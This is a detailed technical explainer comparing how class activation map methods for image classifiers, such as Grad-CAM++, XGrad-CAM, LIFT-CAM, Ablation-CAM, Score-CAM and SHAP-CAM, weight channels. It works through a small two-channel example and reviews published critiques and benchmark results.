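*Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a problem with objects that cover few cells. Its example has three feature maps of 80 cells each, in which a pattern occupies 15, 4 and 2 cells. The activation and the gradient are both 1 in those cells and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM's weights are then 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the parts of the image that only the third channel responds to nearly vanish from the heatmap. The same could happen to the smaller of two dogs if it excites a different channel from the larger one.

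Their remedy is to give each positive gradient its own coefficient. They write the coefficient as α, but $q$ avoids confusion with the channel weight here. With $g_{ij}$ for the gradient $\partial y^c/\partial A^k_{ij}$, the rule is

$$\alpha_k^c = \sum_{i,j} q_{ij}^{kc}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(g_{ij}), \qquad q_{ij}^{kc} = \frac{g_{ij}^2}{2g_{ij}^2 + g_{ij}^3\sum_{a,b}A^k_{ab}} = \frac{1}{2 + g_{ij}\sum_{a,b}A^k_{ab}},$$

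and $q$ is zero where the gradient is zero.

To derive this, Chattopadhay and colleagues start with CAM's equation, in which the score equals the sum over channels of each channel's weight times its total activation. They substitute the first formula into it and differentiate twice with respect to one activation. Solving for $q$ gives a ratio containing second and third derivatives of the score. In a network with only linear layers and ReLUs, those derivatives of the logit are zero wherever they exist. They therefore use $\exp(y^c)$ as the score. Its second and third derivatives are $\exp(y^c)\,g^2$ and $\exp(y^c)\,g^3$, and the exponential cancels out of the ratio.

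In the two-channel example, both feature maps have a total activation of 4. The gradient of 2 in channel 1 gets $q = 1/(2+8) = 0.1$, so the channel weight is 0.2. Each gradient of 1 in channel 2 gets $q = 1/(2+4) = 1/6$, and the two together make 1/3. The map is

$$0.2A^1 + \tfrac{1}{3}A^2 \approx \begin{pmatrix} 1.13 & 0.33 \\ 0.33 & 0.33 \end{pmatrix},$$

with about 53% in the top left cell.

For the three imagined feature maps, the formula gives a pattern of $n$ cells the weight $n/(n+2)$, or about 0.88, 0.67 and 0.5. The largest weight is 1.8 times the smallest, compared with 7.5 times under Grad-CAM. The formula therefore partly evens out the weights of patterns with different footprints, at least when gradients and activations are as large as 1.

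Lerma and Lucas object to almost every step of the derivation. CAM's equation gives one condition per class, but there is an unknown $q$ for every neuron, so there are infinitely many solutions. In the two-channel example, cancelling the exponential leaves $4\alpha_1 + 4\alpha_2 = 1$, which is true for any two weights that add up to 0.25. The Grad-CAM++ weights add up to 0.53, so they aren't a solution.

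One reason is that the derivation treats $q$ as a constant, although $q$ depends on the activations. Lerma and Lucas compare this to solving $qx = x^2$ by differentiating both sides, which gives $q = 2x$ instead of the correct $q = x$. They also find that the derivation leaves out the mixed second derivatives, which describe how a change in one neuron alters another neuron's gradient.

The exponential is arbitrary too. Chattopadhay and colleagues only require a smooth score, and $\exp(\lambda y^c)$ is smooth for any positive $\lambda$, so nothing in the derivation favours $\lambda = 1$. Using this score would multiply the second term of the denominator by $\lambda$. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, every $q$ approaches 1/2 and the rule becomes the positive-gradient rule, up to a constant factor. A large $\lambda$ would even out the three footprints almost completely.

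A badly derived formula could still be a good heuristic, so Lerma and Lucas also checked the values it produces. For one image, most values of the second term in the last convolutional layer of a VGG16 lay between −0.2 and 0.15, which is small compared with 2. Over 10,000 images from ImageNetV2, a newer test set for the ImageNet classes, the non-zero coefficients clustered around 1/2. If every $q$ is 1/2, the Grad-CAM++ weight is half the sum of the positive gradients, which is $Z/2$ times the Grad-CAM⁺ weight. Normalisation removes this factor.

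The two-channel example departs from 1/2 because its second terms are 8 and 4. Each term is the neuron's gradient times the channel's total activation, which is the number of points the channel would contribute if all its cells had that gradient. The terms are large here because only two channels share a score of 10. The last convolutional layer of a VGG16 has 512 channels, and each usually accounts for only a small part of the logit. The evening-out that motivated Grad-CAM++ should therefore be mostly absent there, except in channels with an unusually large share of the score.

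Lerma and Lucas then compared the resulting heatmaps by multiplying each photograph by its heatmap, which darkened the regions where the heatmap was dim, and feeding the product back to the network. For 4,219 images that the network classified correctly with a probability above 0.5, they calculated the geometric mean of the ratio of the class probability under Grad-CAM++ to that under Grad-CAM⁺. The mean was only 1.06 with gradients of the logit and 1.01 with gradients of the probability. Most of the advantage of Grad-CAM++ over ordinary Grad-CAM came from dropping the negative gradients.

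The two methods are closer to "equivalent" for probability maps than for logit maps. With logits, the logarithm of the ratio had a standard deviation of 0.41, or a factor of about 1.5 in either direction on individual images. The methods are close on average, but their maps for a given photograph may still differ.

Lerma and Lucas also warn that the formula is numerically unstable. The coefficients in their 10,000 images ranged from about −1.4 million to 559,000, because the denominator approaches zero when the second term is near −2. I think this matters less than those values suggest, because the layer here ends in a ReLU. Its total activation can't be negative, so the second term can be −2 only if the gradient is negative. The ReLU around the gradient then multiplies the coefficient by zero, which keeps these extremes out of the channel weight. Software still has to guard against a denominator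 of exactly zero. The extremes would become a problem in a layer with negative activations, or if someone removed the ReLU around the gradients.

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) likewise names the ratio as one reason a Grad-CAM++ map can change abruptly when the image or the network changes slightly. The same reply applies when activations are non-negative. The gradients can still jump when a ReLU in the head switches on or off, but this also affects Grad-CAM. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Image Analysis* (2025) describes a variant, Smooth Grad-CAM++, that averages the maps from several copies of the image with random noise added.

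### Weighting the gradients by activation

Fu, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Axiom-based Grad-CAM*, ask why the weight should be an average of gradients in the first place. They start from two properties that they want the weighted channel sum to have, before any ReLU. The first is conservation, which requires the cells of the map to add up to the class score:

$$y^c = \sum_{i,j}\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k_{ij}$$

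The second requirement, called sensitivity, applies to each channel separately. The total a channel adds to the map, summed over its cells, should equal the drop in the score when that whole channel is set to zero.

A network with a nonlinear head may not allow both at once. Fu and colleagues therefore add up the violations of the two properties and look for weights that make the total small. Their approximate solution, XGrad-CAM, is an average of the gradients in which each neuron counts in proportion to its activation:

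$$\alpha_k^c = \sum_{i,j}\frac{A^k_{ij}}{\sum_{a,b}A^k_{ab}}\,\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

In channel 1 of the example, all the activation is in the top left cell, so the weight is simply that cell's gradient, 2. In channel 2 all four neurons count equally, which gives 0.5, the same as the plain mean. The map is

$$2A^1 + 0.5A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 8.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

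Its cells add up to 10, the class score. Multiplying the formula by the channel's total activation shows why:

$$\alpha_k^c\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij} = \sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}\,\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The right side sums gradient times activation over the channel. For a linear head, this sum is exactly the channel's contribution. Channel 1 adds 8 points to the map and channel 2 adds 2.

Grad-CAM's weight reflects the effect of raising every activation in a channel by the same amount, while XGrad-CAM's reflects the effect of raising every activation by the same percentage. Neurons with zero activation then stay at zero, so their gradients don't affect XGrad-CAM's weight. If the bottom right neuron of channel 1 had an activation of 1 instead of 0, the weight would become (4×2 − 1×6)/5 = 0.4. Multiplying this by the new total activation of 5 gives the channel's new contribution, 2.

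Within channel 2, XGrad-CAM still spreads the 2 points over all four cells, although they come from the bottom row, because a single weight can only distribute a channel's points in proportion to its activations. HiResCAM avoids this by multiplying gradient and activation cell by cell, without pooling.

Conservation alone is also a weak requirement. Any map with a positive sum satisfies it after multiplication by a suitable constant, which doesn't change the relative brightness of the cells. For instance, the positive-gradient map adds up to 4, so multiplying it by 2.5 makes it add up to 10, but the top left cell still has 62.5% of the total. Sensitivity constrains the map more, because it determines how much weight each channel gets relative to the others.

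With a nonlinear head, XGrad-CAM meets the two properties only approximately. For a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, Fu and colleagues prove that

$$y^c = \sum_k\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}\,\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ collects the biases of the later layers, each multiplied by the gradient of the score with respect to its neuron. Fu and colleagues also published a script that checks this equation on any image. XGrad-CAM's map adds up to $y^c - \varepsilon$, so it conserves the score only if $\varepsilon$ is small. The overshoot in the earlier case $y = \max(a-1, 0)$ is an error of this kind, caused by the bias of −1.

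To test this in practice, Fu and colleagues ran 1,000 images through each of several networks, including AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-101. In the last layer that still has a grid, the bias term was small on average. They also neglect a term for how the other channels' gradients change when one channel goes to zero, and this term was small too. In shallow layers the neglected terms were large, so the argument for XGrad-CAM does not hold there.

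They then measured the remaining errors for VGG-16 on the ImageNet validation images. The conservation error is the absolute difference between the score and the map's sum, as a fraction of the score's absolute value. For the sensitivity error, they compared each channel's share of the map with the fall in the score when that channel is set to zero. They added up the absolute differences across channels and divided by the sum of the absolute falls.

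| Method | Sensitivity error | Conservation error |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.313 | 0.303 |
| Grad-CAM++ | far above 1 | far above 1 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.085 | 0.051 |

Grad-CAM's error in the two-channel example is 1.2 on both measures, about four times as large as on VGG-16. The example shows what can go wrong with a mean gradient, but the heatmap for a typical photograph won't lose its most important cell this way. An error of 0.3 is still substantial for a method that people use to check what a network relied on.

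XGrad-CAM's formula comes from minimising these two errors, so its low figures aren't independent evidence for the method. They mainly confirm that the neglected terms are small in VGG-16. The figures for Grad-CAM++ make it look worse than they should, because it sums gradients without dividing by the number of cells. With coefficients near 1/2 on a 14×14 grid, its weights are about 98 times the mean positive gradients. Normalising the heatmap removes this factor, but the errors still include it. Fu and colleagues suggest that the large errors may explain why Grad-CAM++ separates classes poorly, but a constant factor can't affect class separation. A more likely cause is that Grad-CAM++ ignores negative gradients.

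Other papers describe XGrad-CAM slightly differently. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (2024) gives the weight as an average over the cells instead of a sum. In the example, this would produce weights of 0.5 and 0.125 and a map that adds up to 2.5. The heatmap looks the same after normalisation, but reading the cells as points of the score requires the sum. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Image Analysis* lists implementation invariance among the method's axioms. This axiom requires that two networks computing the same function get the same explanation, but Fu and colleagues say that gradient-based CAM methods violate it.

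### Adding up the contributions

LIFT-CAM, from *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* by Jung and Oh, pools by adding. It computes a DeepLIFT contribution for every neuron, with zero activations as the reference, and uses the sum over the channel as the weight:

$$\alpha_k^c = \sum_{i,j}C^k_{ij}$$

In the example, the channel weights are 8 and 2, and the map is

$$8A^1 + 2A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 34 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

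The weights add up to the score of 10, while the cells of the map add up to 40.

Jung and Oh have a serious argument for these weights. They complain that most methods of this family choose their weights by guesswork, even though the map itself has a simple, linear form. They propose to treat each channel as a feature that is either present or absent, and to approximate the score by a linear function of these on-off variables:

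$$g(z) = \alpha_0 + \sum_k \alpha_k z_k, \qquad z_k \in \{0, 1\}$$

Weighting the channels then becomes a problem of dividing a score among features that act together. Shapley values are a well-studied way to do this. They average each channel's effect over all the orders in which the channels could be added, and they are the only solution with three desirable properties. One of these is that the shares add up to the difference between the full score and the score with every channel absent.

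Computing Shapley values exactly is impractical for hundreds of channels. DeepLIFT approximates them in a single backward pass, and Jung and Oh show that the result is exact for a linear head. The approximation should also be good for heads with few nonlinear layers, like VGG's. They also estimated Shapley values directly by averaging over random channel orders, and better estimates produced better maps. On the PASCAL VOC photographs, when only the highlighted regions remained, the class's probability fell by an average of 22.93% with one order and 16.71% with 100.

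This is a good argument for using 8 and 2 to measure how much each channel matters, but it doesn't justify multiplying the feature maps by them. In the linear model, $\alpha_k$ multiplies a variable that is 1 when the channel is present, so $\alpha_k$ is the channel's whole contribution. In the heatmap, $\alpha_k$ multiplies the activations, which were already used to compute that contribution. A gradient is in points per unit of activation, so multiplying it by an activation gives points. A contribution is already in points, so multiplying it by an activation gives points times activation, which is not a share of any score.

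For a linear head, LIFT-CAM's weight equals XGrad-CAM's weight times the channel's total activation. Both channels in the example have a total activation of 4, so the two maps differ only by a factor of 4 and look identical after normalisation. Doubling every activation in channel 2 and halving the head's weights for that channel reveals the difference between the methods without changing the network's score or any neuron's contribution. A ReLU network allows this change for any channel, since one can double a filter's weights and bias and halve the weights that the next layer applies to its output.

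| Pooling rule | Channel weights | Top left cell's share of the map | Share after rescaling channel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean gradient (Grad-CAM) | −1 and 0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Mean positive gradient (Grad-CAM⁺) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.2 and 0.33 | 53% | 53% |
| Activation-weighted gradient (XGrad-CAM) | 2 and 0.5 | 85% | 85% |
| Summed contributions (LIFT-CAM) | 8 and 2 | 85% | 75% |

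The heatmaps from the gradient-based rules don't change, because the smaller gradients cancel the larger activations. LIFT-CAM still gives channel 2 a weight of 2, which now multiplies activations of 2, so its heatmap becomes 36 in the top left cell and 4 in each of the others. This heatmap changes even though the network computes the same function and each neuron contributes the same amount.

LIFT-CAM differs from CAM in the same way on the pooled linear head, where CAM's weights are exact. CAM multiplies channel $k$ by $w_k^c$, while LIFT-CAM multiplies it by $w_k^c$ times the channel's mean activation, which gives extra weight to channels that are strongly active overall. This may show the object more clearly, but the map no longer divides the class score among locations.

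LIFT-CAM's main advantage is the neuron score it starts from. With the saturated head from earlier, $y = \min(1, a_1 + a_2)$, XGrad-CAM would produce a blank map because all the gradients are zero. DeepLIFT still credits both neurons, so LIFT-CAM's map would not be blank.

One can keep this advantage without counting the activations twice by dividing each channel's summed contributions by its total activation:

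$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{\sum_{i,j}C^k_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}}$$

For a linear head, this is XGrad-CAM. For a nonlinear head, the map's values sum to the difference between the score and the score with all channels set to zero, because DeepLIFT's contributions do.

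## Measuring channel weights by removing or isolating channels

One can make a change and run the network again to measure how the class score responds, instead of predicting the response from a gradient. One method is to delete a channel and measure how far the score falls. Another is to keep only the part of the photograph where the channel is active and measure how much of the score remains. Neither method needs gradients. Pham (2023) mentions this in *Overview of Class Activation Maps for Visualization Explainability* as an advantage for networks in deployment formats such as ONNX, where gradients may be unavailable.

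### Setting a channel to zero

Desai and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Ablation-CAM*, delete one channel at a time by setting all its activations to zero. The channel weight is the relative fall in the class score,

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{y^c - y^c_{-k}}{y^c},$$

where $y^c_{-k}$ is the score without channel $k$. In the two-channel example with its fully connected head, deleting channel 1 lowers the score from 10 to 2, and deleting channel 2 lowers it from 10 to 8. The weights are therefore 0.8 and 0.2, and the map is

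$$0.8A^1 + 0.2A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 3.4 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The gradient of −6 has no influence here, because its neuron is already off.

This is the LIFT-CAM map divided by 10, so it also counts the activations twice. Dividing each fall by the channel's total activation would again correct the double counting.

The main argument for deleting channels is that gradients can vanish when the class score saturates. For example, if the head is $y = \min(1, a_1 + a_2)$ and both activations are 0.6, the sum is 1.2, so both gradients are zero, but deleting either channel lowers the score from 1 to 0.6. Desai and Ramaswamy show PASCAL VOC photographs that saturate a VGG16's class score. In these, Grad-CAM also highlights objects of other classes, while Ablation-CAM stays closer to objects of the right class.

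Their measurements on ImageNet also suggest that the head matters. They kept only the brightest pixels of each heatmap and calculated the average drop, the mean relative loss in the class's probability. With 30% of the pixels, the drop for VGG-16 was 38.85% with Ablation-CAM and 43.36% with Grad-CAM. For AlexNet, the drops were 77.19% and 81.32%, respectively. With 20% of the pixels, the two methods were nearly equal on ResNet-50, at 31.01% and 31.70%.

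On ResNet-50, Ablation-CAM did better on about 40% of the images and Grad-CAM on about 35%. Desai and Ramaswamy expected this near-tie because ResNet-50 lacks VGG-16's stack of fully connected layers. With ResNet-50's head, CAM's weights already divide the score exactly, so removing channels has no gradient error to correct. The two methods' maps still differ because Ablation-CAM's weights, like LIFT-CAM's, also include each channel's mean activation.

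### Masking the photograph with a feature map

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, leave the channels intact and alter the photograph instead. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Run the photograph through the network and save the feature maps of the chosen layer.
2. Enlarge feature map $A^k$ to the size of the photograph.
3. Scale the enlarged map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. This is the mask.
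4. Multiply the photograph by the mask, pixel by pixel, so that regions where the channel is inactive fade out.
5. Run the masked photograph through the whole network, record the score for class $c$ and subtract the score of a fixed baseline image.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for every channel, turn the results into positive weights with a softmax across channels, and compute the weighted channel sum and its ReLU.

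The baseline has no effect on the final heatmap, because subtracting the same number from every channel's score leaves the softmax unchanged.

Wang and colleagues motivate this with what they call false confidence. They took three channels with Grad-CAM weights of 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021 and masked the photograph with each. The channel with the highest weight raised the class score the least. They conclude that gradients misjudge the importance of channels, but the example is weaker evidence than it looks, because a Grad-CAM weight applies to each unit of activation, so a channel with a high weight and low activations may contribute little. This can happen even under CAM's pooled linear head, where the weights are exact.

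A channel's Score-CAM weight describes the region where the channel is active, including whatever other channels detect there, so it can differ from the channel's own effect on the score. Suppose the two-channel example had a third channel with the same feature map as channel 1 but weights of zero in the head. Deleting the third channel would not change the scores, so Ablation-CAM would give it a weight of zero. Score-CAM would give it the same weight as channel 1 because the two masks are identical.

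Channel 2 contributes 2 of the score's 10 points, but all its activations are 1, so step 3 divides zero by zero. Software needs a special rule for channels whose activations are all equal.

### Optimising the mask

Score-CAM tests one feature map at a time, but the finished heatmap is a mixture of all of them. Zhang, Torres and colleagues (2023), in *Opti-CAM*, test the mixture itself. They start with a set of weights, combine the feature maps, enlarge and normalise the result, and multiply the photograph by it. They then adjust the weights to maximise the class score of the masked photograph. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* gives the objective as

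$$\max_{\beta}\; y^c\big(x \odot H_\beta\big), \qquad H_\beta = s\Big(\mathrm{Up}\Big(\sum_k \mathrm{softmax}(\beta)_k A^k\Big)\Big),$$

where $x$ is the photograph, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, $\mathrm{Up}$ enlarges the map and $s$ scales it to the range from 0 to 1. The softmax values at the optimum are the channel weights.

These weights may produce a good mask, but they don't measure the importance of individual channels. In the two-channel example, channel 2 adds the same amount to every cell, and the scaling removes that amount. Any mixture that includes channel 1 therefore gives a mask with 1 in the top left cell and 0 elsewhere, so weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give the same mask as weights of 0.1 and 0.9. The same ambiguity exists in ResNet-50, whose last convolutional layer has 2,048 channels but only 49 cells, so infinitely many sets of weights give the same heatmap.

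A high score for the masked photograph also doesn't guarantee that the bright regions matter. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* tests heatmap methods on a VGG-like network that cannot use the bottom of the picture. Opti-CAM scored 32.7 on a measure of brightness in that region, where 0 is correct, compared with 22.7 for Grad-CAM, 21.0 for Ablation-CAM and 19.9 for Score-CAM. Opti-CAM's result is probably this high because brightness in the unseen region can't lower the masked photograph's score, so the optimisation does nothing to remove it.

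### Averaging over the orders of adding channels

Deleting channels one at a time can also miss channels that matter. In the earlier example, $y = \min(1, a_1 + a_2)$, when both activations are 1, deleting either channel leaves the score at 1 because the other is enough by itself. Both channels therefore get a weight of zero, just as they do with gradients. If both channels are emptied and only one is restored, the score rises from 0 to 1, so under this test each channel gets credit for the whole score.

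Shapley values fall between these extremes because they average what each channel adds to the score over every order in which one could restore the channels. With two channels, whichever is restored first adds 1 and the other adds 0. Each channel therefore averages 0.5 over the two orders, and the two averages add up to the full score of 1.

| Measurement | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
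| Deleting one channel | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Restoring one channel to an empty layer | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

For $N$ channels, the general formula is

$$\phi_k = \frac{1}{N!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[F\big(P_k^\pi \cup \{k\}\big) - F\big(P_k^\pi\big)\Big],$$

where $\pi$ runs over all orders, $P_k^\pi$ contains the channels that come before $k$ in that order, and $F$ is the class score with only the listed channels present and the rest at zero.

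SHAP-CAM, from *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping*, samples some of these orders at random. For each one, it starts with every channel at zero, restores them one by one and records how much each restoration changes the score. A channel's weight is the average change from restoring it, taken over the sampled orders.

Jung and Oh tested 1, 10 and 100 orders with VGG16 networks on 1,000 images from each of three datasets. The table gives the average drop, as a percentage, when the highlighted regions remain (lower is better) and after removing them (higher is better). The SHAP-CAM figures are averages of ten runs.

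| Method | Keep: ImageNet | Keep: VOC | Keep: COCO | Remove: ImageNet | Remove: VOC | Remove: COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP-CAM, 1 order | 28.16 | 22.93 | 23.98 | 32.64 | 17.35 | 24.07 |
| SHAP-CAM, 10 orders | 27.54 | 17.53 | 19.07 | 32.99 | 19.95 | 27.50 |
| SHAP-CAM, 100 orders | 27.48 | 16.71 | 18.27 | 33.03 | 20.64 | 27.65 |
| LIFT-CAM | 29.15 | 17.15 | 18.65 | 32.95 | 20.09 | 26.34 |
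| Ablation-CAM | 29.41 | 25.49 | 23.99 | 32.52 | 19.42 | 26.75 |
| Score-CAM | 29.91 | 17.49 | 23.66 | 27.52 | 14.12 | 17.35 |
| Grad-CAM | 31.89 | 30.73 | 30.74 | 30.60 | 17.43 | 25.66 |

Using more orders improves results on every measure, but most of the improvement comes from the first ten. On ImageNet, a single order comes close to the final result.

Score-CAM scores better than Grad-CAM when the highlighted regions are kept, but worst of the methods compared when they are removed. The first test resembles the way Score-CAM chooses its weights, since both run the network on a masked photograph. Wang and colleagues used a version of that test when they reported an average drop of 31.5% for Score-CAM and 47.8% for Grad-CAM on 2,000 ImageNet images, so their comparison is not very independent of the method. Jung and Oh also warn that these measures give better scores to heatmaps with large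 values. When they ranked the pixels and kept or removed the same number for each method, Score-CAM did worse than Grad-CAM in both tests.

### When one backward pass is enough

With a linear head, there is no need to sample orders or even to delete channels. Let $C_k$ be the summed contribution of channel $k$, which is its gradients times its activations, added over all cells. The score with a set $S$ of channels present is then

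$$F(S) = b + \sum_{k \in S} C_k,$$

where $b$ is the bias. Restoring channel $k$ always adds $C_k$, whichever channels are already there, so its Shapley value is $C_k$. Deleting it from the full set removes $C_k$ too. In the two-channel example, this gives 8 and 2 either way, and Ablation-CAM only divides both numbers by the score of 10. One backward pass supplies all the gradients, and hence every $C_k$.

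VGG-16's head is not linear, but LIFT-CAM and Ablation-CAM weights are still close to Shapley values there. Jung and Oh estimated the Shapley values from 10,000 sampled channel orders and compared each method's weights with them using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two sets of weights are proportional. LIFT-CAM reached 0.980 on ImageNet, 0.918 on VOC and 0.924 on COCO, and Ablation-CAM reached 0.972, 0.888 and 0.908. Pairs of channels that can fully replace each other therefore seem to be uncommon, at least among the channels with the largest weights.

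Score-CAM's similarity was only 0.195, 0.181 and 0.157. That fits the thought experiment with the third channel, although the softmax across channels may also explain some of the gap. XGrad-CAM's similarities of 0.406, 0.327 and 0.350 are weaker evidence against the method, because its weights are per unit of activation and wouldn't be proportional to Shapley values even for a linear head.

LIFT-CAM's single pass only approximates the Shapley values if the head is nonlinear. With $a_1 = 3$ and $a_2 = 1$ in the saturated head, DeepLIFT divides the score in proportion to the activations, giving 0.75 and 0.25. The Shapley values are still 0.5 and 0.5, because either channel alone produces the full score.

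### The cost of rerunning the network

Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM need one forward pass per channel. For the last convolutional layer, that means 512 passes for VGG-16 and 2,048 for ResNet-50. SHAP-CAM needs one pass per channel for each order, so 100 orders take 51,200 passes for one photograph on VGG-16. The 10,000 orders in the comparison above take about 5 million passes.

These passes require different amounts of computation. Deleting or restoring a channel affects only the head, so software can save the feature maps once and rerun the remaining layers. Score-CAM changes the photograph, so it has to run the entire network every time. In *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, Cai (2025) reports that Score-CAM took more than 32 hours, or a little over two seconds per image, to process the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with a ResNet-50. Grad-CAM took 30 minutes. The delay hardly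 matters for a single photograph, but it makes Score-CAM too slow for many large-scale checks.

Testing spatial positions instead of channels reduces the number of forward passes. Pham describes Recipro-CAM, which keeps the activations at one position at a time, sets all the others to zero and uses the resulting class score as the heatmap value at that position. The method doesn't use channel weights, and it needs only 49 passes for ResNet-50's 7×7 grid.

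Cai goes further and replaces the repeated passes with a formula. His method, ShapleyCAM, also divides the score among cells, treating all the activations at a position as one player. If the score were exactly linear in the activations, a cell's Shapley value would be gradient times activation, summed over channels. To allow for curvature, Cai adds a second-order correction:

$$\phi_{ij} = \sum_k \Big(\frac{\partial U}{\partial A^k_{ij}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,[HA]^k_{ij}\Big) A^k_{ij}$$

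Here $U$ is the score to explain, $H$ is the matrix of its second derivatives, and $HA$ is that matrix multiplied by all the activations. One extra backward pass can compute $HA$ without building the whole matrix. ShapleyCAM then averages the bracketed expression over a channel's cells to get the channel's weight, as Grad-CAM does with plain gradients. ShapleyCAM processed the same 50,000 images in 40 minutes.

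Cai explains $y^c + \ln P^c$ instead of the logit. If the head contains only ReLUs and linear layers, the logit has no useful second derivatives, as with Grad-CAM++, so the correction comes entirely from the softmax. The correction made almost no difference on ResNet-50, where the average drop was 13.85% for ShapleyCAM and 13.84% for Grad-CAM when both methods used the same score. The formula also fails on the flat part of $\min(1, a_1 + a_2)$, the case that makes Shapley values attractive. The first and second derivatives are both zero there, so the formula gives both neurons zero instead of 0.5.

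### Inputs unlike the training data

A network's response to an altered input may reveal little about its response to the original. Score-CAM's masked photographs have dark or evenly coloured areas with soft edges, unlike most training images. The class score may therefore fall because the mask removed evidence for the class or because the image looks unusual. The mask can also add evidence if its outline resembles the object.

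Setting one channel to zero is a milder change. After a ReLU, a feature map of zeros means the filter found nothing, which also happens with ordinary photographs. But the other channels keep their values from the original image, and the combination may be one that no photograph would produce. *DecomCAM* (2024) suggests that zeroing may work poorly on large pretrained models, after Ablation-CAM gave outlying results on a version of CLIP built on a ResNet-50.

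Shapley values depend more heavily on such combinations because, when SHAP-CAM restores a channel, on average about half of the others are still at zero. Its averaging solves the problem of interchangeable channels, but relies on how the head behaves when many channels are missing. Deleting one channel at a time stays closer to the original activations but doesn't solve that problem.

Another option is to replace activations with a more typical value than zero. *Shap-CAM* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a different method from SHAP-CAM, calculates Shapley values for cells and sets the missing cells to the feature map's average. This keeps activations closer to their usual range, but it also changes what the test measures.

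Applying the same idea to whole channels can have a large effect, as the two-channel example shows. Channel 1 has a mean of 1. Replacing all its activations with 1 changes its contribution from 8 to 2 − 6 = −4, so the score falls by 12 points, compared with 8 when they are replaced with zero. Channel 2 already equals its mean everywhere, so replacing it changes nothing, and its 2-point contribution is not counted. Under global average pooling, every channel would get zero, because the head uses only the means. Replacement with the mean measures the effect of a channel's spatial pattern, while replacement with zero also includes the effect of its overall level.

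## Scaling and signs of channel weights before the sum

After computing the channel weights, a method may rescale them or set negative weights to zero before summing the feature maps. Some of these steps leave the final heatmap unchanged, but others change it as much as a different pooling rule would. Papers often treat these steps as implementation details.

### Factors common to all channels

Multiplying every channel weight by the same positive number does not change the normalised heatmap. It multiplies every cell of the weighted channel sum by that number, the final ReLU preserves the proportions between positive cells, and normalising removes the factor. Lerma and Lucas use this to simplify Grad-CAM++. Taking gradients of $\exp(y^c)$ instead of $y^c$ only multiplies every gradient by $\exp(y^c)$. They prefer the plain logit because the exponential grows fast enough to cause numerical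 problems.

A factor common to all the channel weights matters if someone compares the values of unnormalised maps. Selvaraju and colleagues did this in one test, where they rejected a predicted class if the highest value in its map fell below a threshold.

The factor also has to be positive. Wang and colleagues write that Grad-CAM scales its weights to add up to 1, although Selvaraju and colleagues' formula has no such step. In the two-channel example with the fully connected head, Grad-CAM's weights are −1 and 0.5. Dividing them by their sum, −0.5, gives 2 and −1, which add up to 1 but have the opposite signs. The map after the ReLU then has a 7 in the top left cell and zeros elsewhere, which is closer to the true contributions than the original map, but only by chance. Dividing by the sum of the absolute weights keeps the signs unchanged.

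Adding the same number to every weight changes the weighted sum by that number times the plain sum of all the feature maps. The plain sum is the same for every class.

### Factors that differ between channels

The earlier rescaling test, which doubled channel 2's activations and halved its head weights, changed the LIFT-CAM map but not the gradient-based ones. Applying the test to channel 1 instead shows how large the effect can be. Channel 1's one active neuron now has an activation of 8, and the channel's head weights are 1, 0, 0 and −3. The score is still 10, and channel 1 still contributes 8 of it.

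| Method | Weights before | Weights after | Top left and other cells, before | Top left and other cells, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, before the ReLU | −1 and 0.5 | −0.5 and 0.5 | −3.5 and 0.5 | −3.5 and 0.5 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.2 and 0.33 | 0.1 and 0.33 | 1.13 and 0.33 | 1.13 and 0.33 |
| XGrad-CAM | 2 and 0.5 | 1 and 0.5 | 8.5 and 0.5 | 8.5 and 0.5 |
| LIFT-CAM | 8 and 2 | 8 and 2 | 34 and 2 | 66 and 2 |
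| Ablation-CAM | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 3.4 and 0.2 | 6.6 and 0.2 |

For LIFT-CAM and Ablation-CAM, the top left cell goes from 17 times as bright as the others to 33 times.

In the gradient-based maps, the smaller gradients again cancel the larger activations. The extra coefficient in Grad-CAM++ doesn't change this, because it depends on the gradient times the total activation, which stays the same. The weights in LIFT-CAM and Ablation-CAM don't shrink, so doubling a channel's activations makes it twice as bright.

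Score-CAM has the same weakness. Doubling a channel's activations leaves its mask and weight unchanged, but the final sum uses the unscaled feature maps. Opti-CAM can compensate by giving the doubled channel a smaller weight, since it searches for the best mixture.

With weights based on summed contributions, a channel's brightness in the heatmap grows with the square of its activations. If two channels contribute equally to the score, the one with larger activations and smaller outgoing weights will look brighter, and a user comparing them would wrongly conclude that it matters more.

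Passing the rescaling test doesn't make a map accurate, however. Grad-CAM passes it and still leaves the most important cell blank.

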